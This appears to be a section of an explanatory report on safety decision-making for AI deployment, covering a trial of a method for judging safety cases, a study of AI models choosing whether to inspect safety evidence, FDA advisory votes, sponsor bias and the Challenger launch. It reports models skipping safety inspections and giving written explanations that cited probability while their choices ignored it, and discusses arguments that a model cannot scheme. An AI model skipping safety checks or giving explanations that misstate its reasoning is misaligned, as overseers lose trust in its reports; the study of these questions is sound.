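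To support the statement, the decision-maker has to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would follow if some evidence weakened, challenge it, and describe how it might need to change. The tests include defending the case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. The decision-maker must also record any unease and look into it. OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o in 2025, but the company had no rule about what to do with that unease.

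A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people and whose chief executive wants to use a Google DeepMind model to write the robots' code. The team began with DeepMind's own argument that the model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims, well enough to cause severe harm. The argument fit RobotCorp poorly because DeepMind had made it for use inside Google, with Google's oversight, and because Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

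The team could not justify deployment as the chief executive first proposed it. They limited the model to a coding agent for the product development team, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. People who disagree about a release may well agree on that smaller decision, and an AI developer could use the same method before setting a launch date.

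The trial shows that a small team can carry out most of the method, but it does not show that the method improves decisions. The team wrote the tests of understanding and never gave them to anyone, had no comparison group, and played both the experts and the decision-maker. Real executives also rely on chains of trust. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers, and they leave open how anyone would show that such trust is justified.

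No published experiment appears to have asked safety staff, executives and board members to judge the same real release file separately and then compared their verdicts. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are closer to a real decision than RobotCorp is, but METR knew Anthropic's ratings in advance.

### AI models that choose whether to look

All these studies gave the judges their evidence, but in practice somebody first has to decide whether to collect it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) studied that choice in four AI models. No people took part, so the results can only suggest questions to ask about staff.

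Each model played a professional about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could deploy immediately or inspect safety evidence first, usually for a points penalty. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling scored zero. Across 900 scenarios, each run five times, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected an offered report 96 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 per cent, GPT-5.5 68 per cent and o3 48 per cent.

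If every problem would lead to a failure, inspection saves 150 points multiplied by the probability of a problem, p. It is therefore worth doing when

cost < 150 × p

Inspection is worth up to 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10 per cent and up to 105 when it is 70 per cent. The ordinary deductions for inspecting were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, so a model that maximised its score would inspect at two of the four deductions when the chance was 10 per cent and at all four when it was 70 per cent. The real models' inspection rates rose by at most 21 percentage points between those two probabilities. The severity of the potential harm had a much larger effect, although it did not change the points. o3 inspected 15 per cent of the time when the potential harm was negligible and 89 per cent when it was high.

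In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when it was free and created no further duties. When inspecting cost 60 points, the rate fell to 72 per cent for Opus, 33 for GPT-5.5, 32 for Sonnet and 18 for o3. A duty to fix whatever they found reduced inspections much less, except when it came with a threat to cancel the deployment, which mainly affected o3.

People sometimes avoid information that would oblige them to act, and Tafveez designed the experiment partly to test whether models do the same. The models mostly did not, but human managers may still avoid such information because they have careers and reputations to protect. The findings apply more directly to companies that let AI agents decide which checks to run. They also give a reason to distrust written explanations, because the models often cited probability in theirs even though changing the probability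 seldom changed their choices.

### Advisers and regulators in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps public records of its advisers' votes and its own decisions, so researchers can count how often the two differ. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with its committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided.

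The pattern is different when only drug votes are counted. Daval and colleagues (2023) examined votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that approval followed 97 per cent of favourable votes but also about a third of unfavourable ones. The earlier study also covered medical devices and gave more attention to safety restrictions, where disagreement was more common. The FDA is therefore stricter than its advisers overall, but this is a poor guide to whether it will approve a new drug.

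In a well-known recent dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the FDA asked 11 advisers in November 2020 whether the one trial that seemed to show a benefit could count as primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned. The FDA had decided a different question from the one it put to them, much as a developer can reach a new verdict by rewording a capability threshold.

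AI developers could copy the FDA's record-keeping. OpenAI doesn't publish how often its chief executive departs from the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, or in which direction. The FDA's figures don't apply to AI developers, because the agency sells nothing. Its officials are likely to take more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, whereas a company loses revenue from the first day of a delay.

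### Who pays for the evidence

Medicine has a much larger record of how funding affects evidence. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Studies sponsored by drug and device companies reported favourable results for effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

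The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsor can also influence the outcome earlier, by choosing the rival drug or the dose. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that 90 per cent favoured the sponsor's drug. The paper's title describes a circle in which olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine.

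Developers run most of the tests of their own models, which is a good reason to read the figures in a system card before its summary and to ask who chose the comparison. OpenAI, for example, mostly compared Astra with its own earlier model. But a drug company nearly always wants its trial to succeed, while a developer has mixed interests in a capability test. A high score on a hacking test advertises the model but also brings costly restrictions, so the bias could go either way. The bias is easier to predict in tests of safeguards, where the developer benefits only from a good result. Nobody has a large set of independent tests of the same models that could be used to measure it.

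### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for Florida was unusually cold, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints would not work. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred separately, and one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. A seal failed the next day and all seven crew members died.

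The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and about 2 per cent at 60°F. A committee that had seen those two figures would probably have chosen to wait, even if its members disagreed about how much a delay mattered.

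In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had accepted a little more seal damage after each flight and had treated the last accepted level as normal, a pattern she called the normalisation of deviance. By her account, NASA's managers followed their usual procedures on the night before the launch and asked for the kind of numerical argument they always required. She rejected the popular view that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

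Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that this account gives too much weight to culture and too little to power. The engineers opposed a cold launch rather than accepting it as normal, and managers overruled them. The commission likewise concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering testified that the company had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it normally had to prove that it was ready.

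Vaughan's account better explains why the shuttle was still flying with seals known to be faulty, and Perrow's better explains the last few hours before the launch. Similarly, an AI developer that compares each model only with the one before can come to accept a slow decline in its models' honesty, and a launch date can shift the burden of proof onto the people with doubts.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a similar split over the shuttle as a whole. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two reviewers who both accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 would reach opposite decisions if one used the engineers' estimate and the other used the managers'. Shuttles flew 135 missions and two were lost, so the engineers' estimate was close. AI developers have no comparable record for checking their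 estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

Challenger is also an unusually simple case. The engineers had identified the part that might fail and the condition that would make it fail, and a warmer day would have removed most of the danger. Safety staff who doubt that an AI model is safe often cannot name the failure they expect or how long it would take to fix. People study this launch because it ended in disaster. NASA had approved 24 earlier shuttle flights by much the same procedure, and every crew had come home. The case can therefore show how a bad decision came about, but not how often that procedure produces one.
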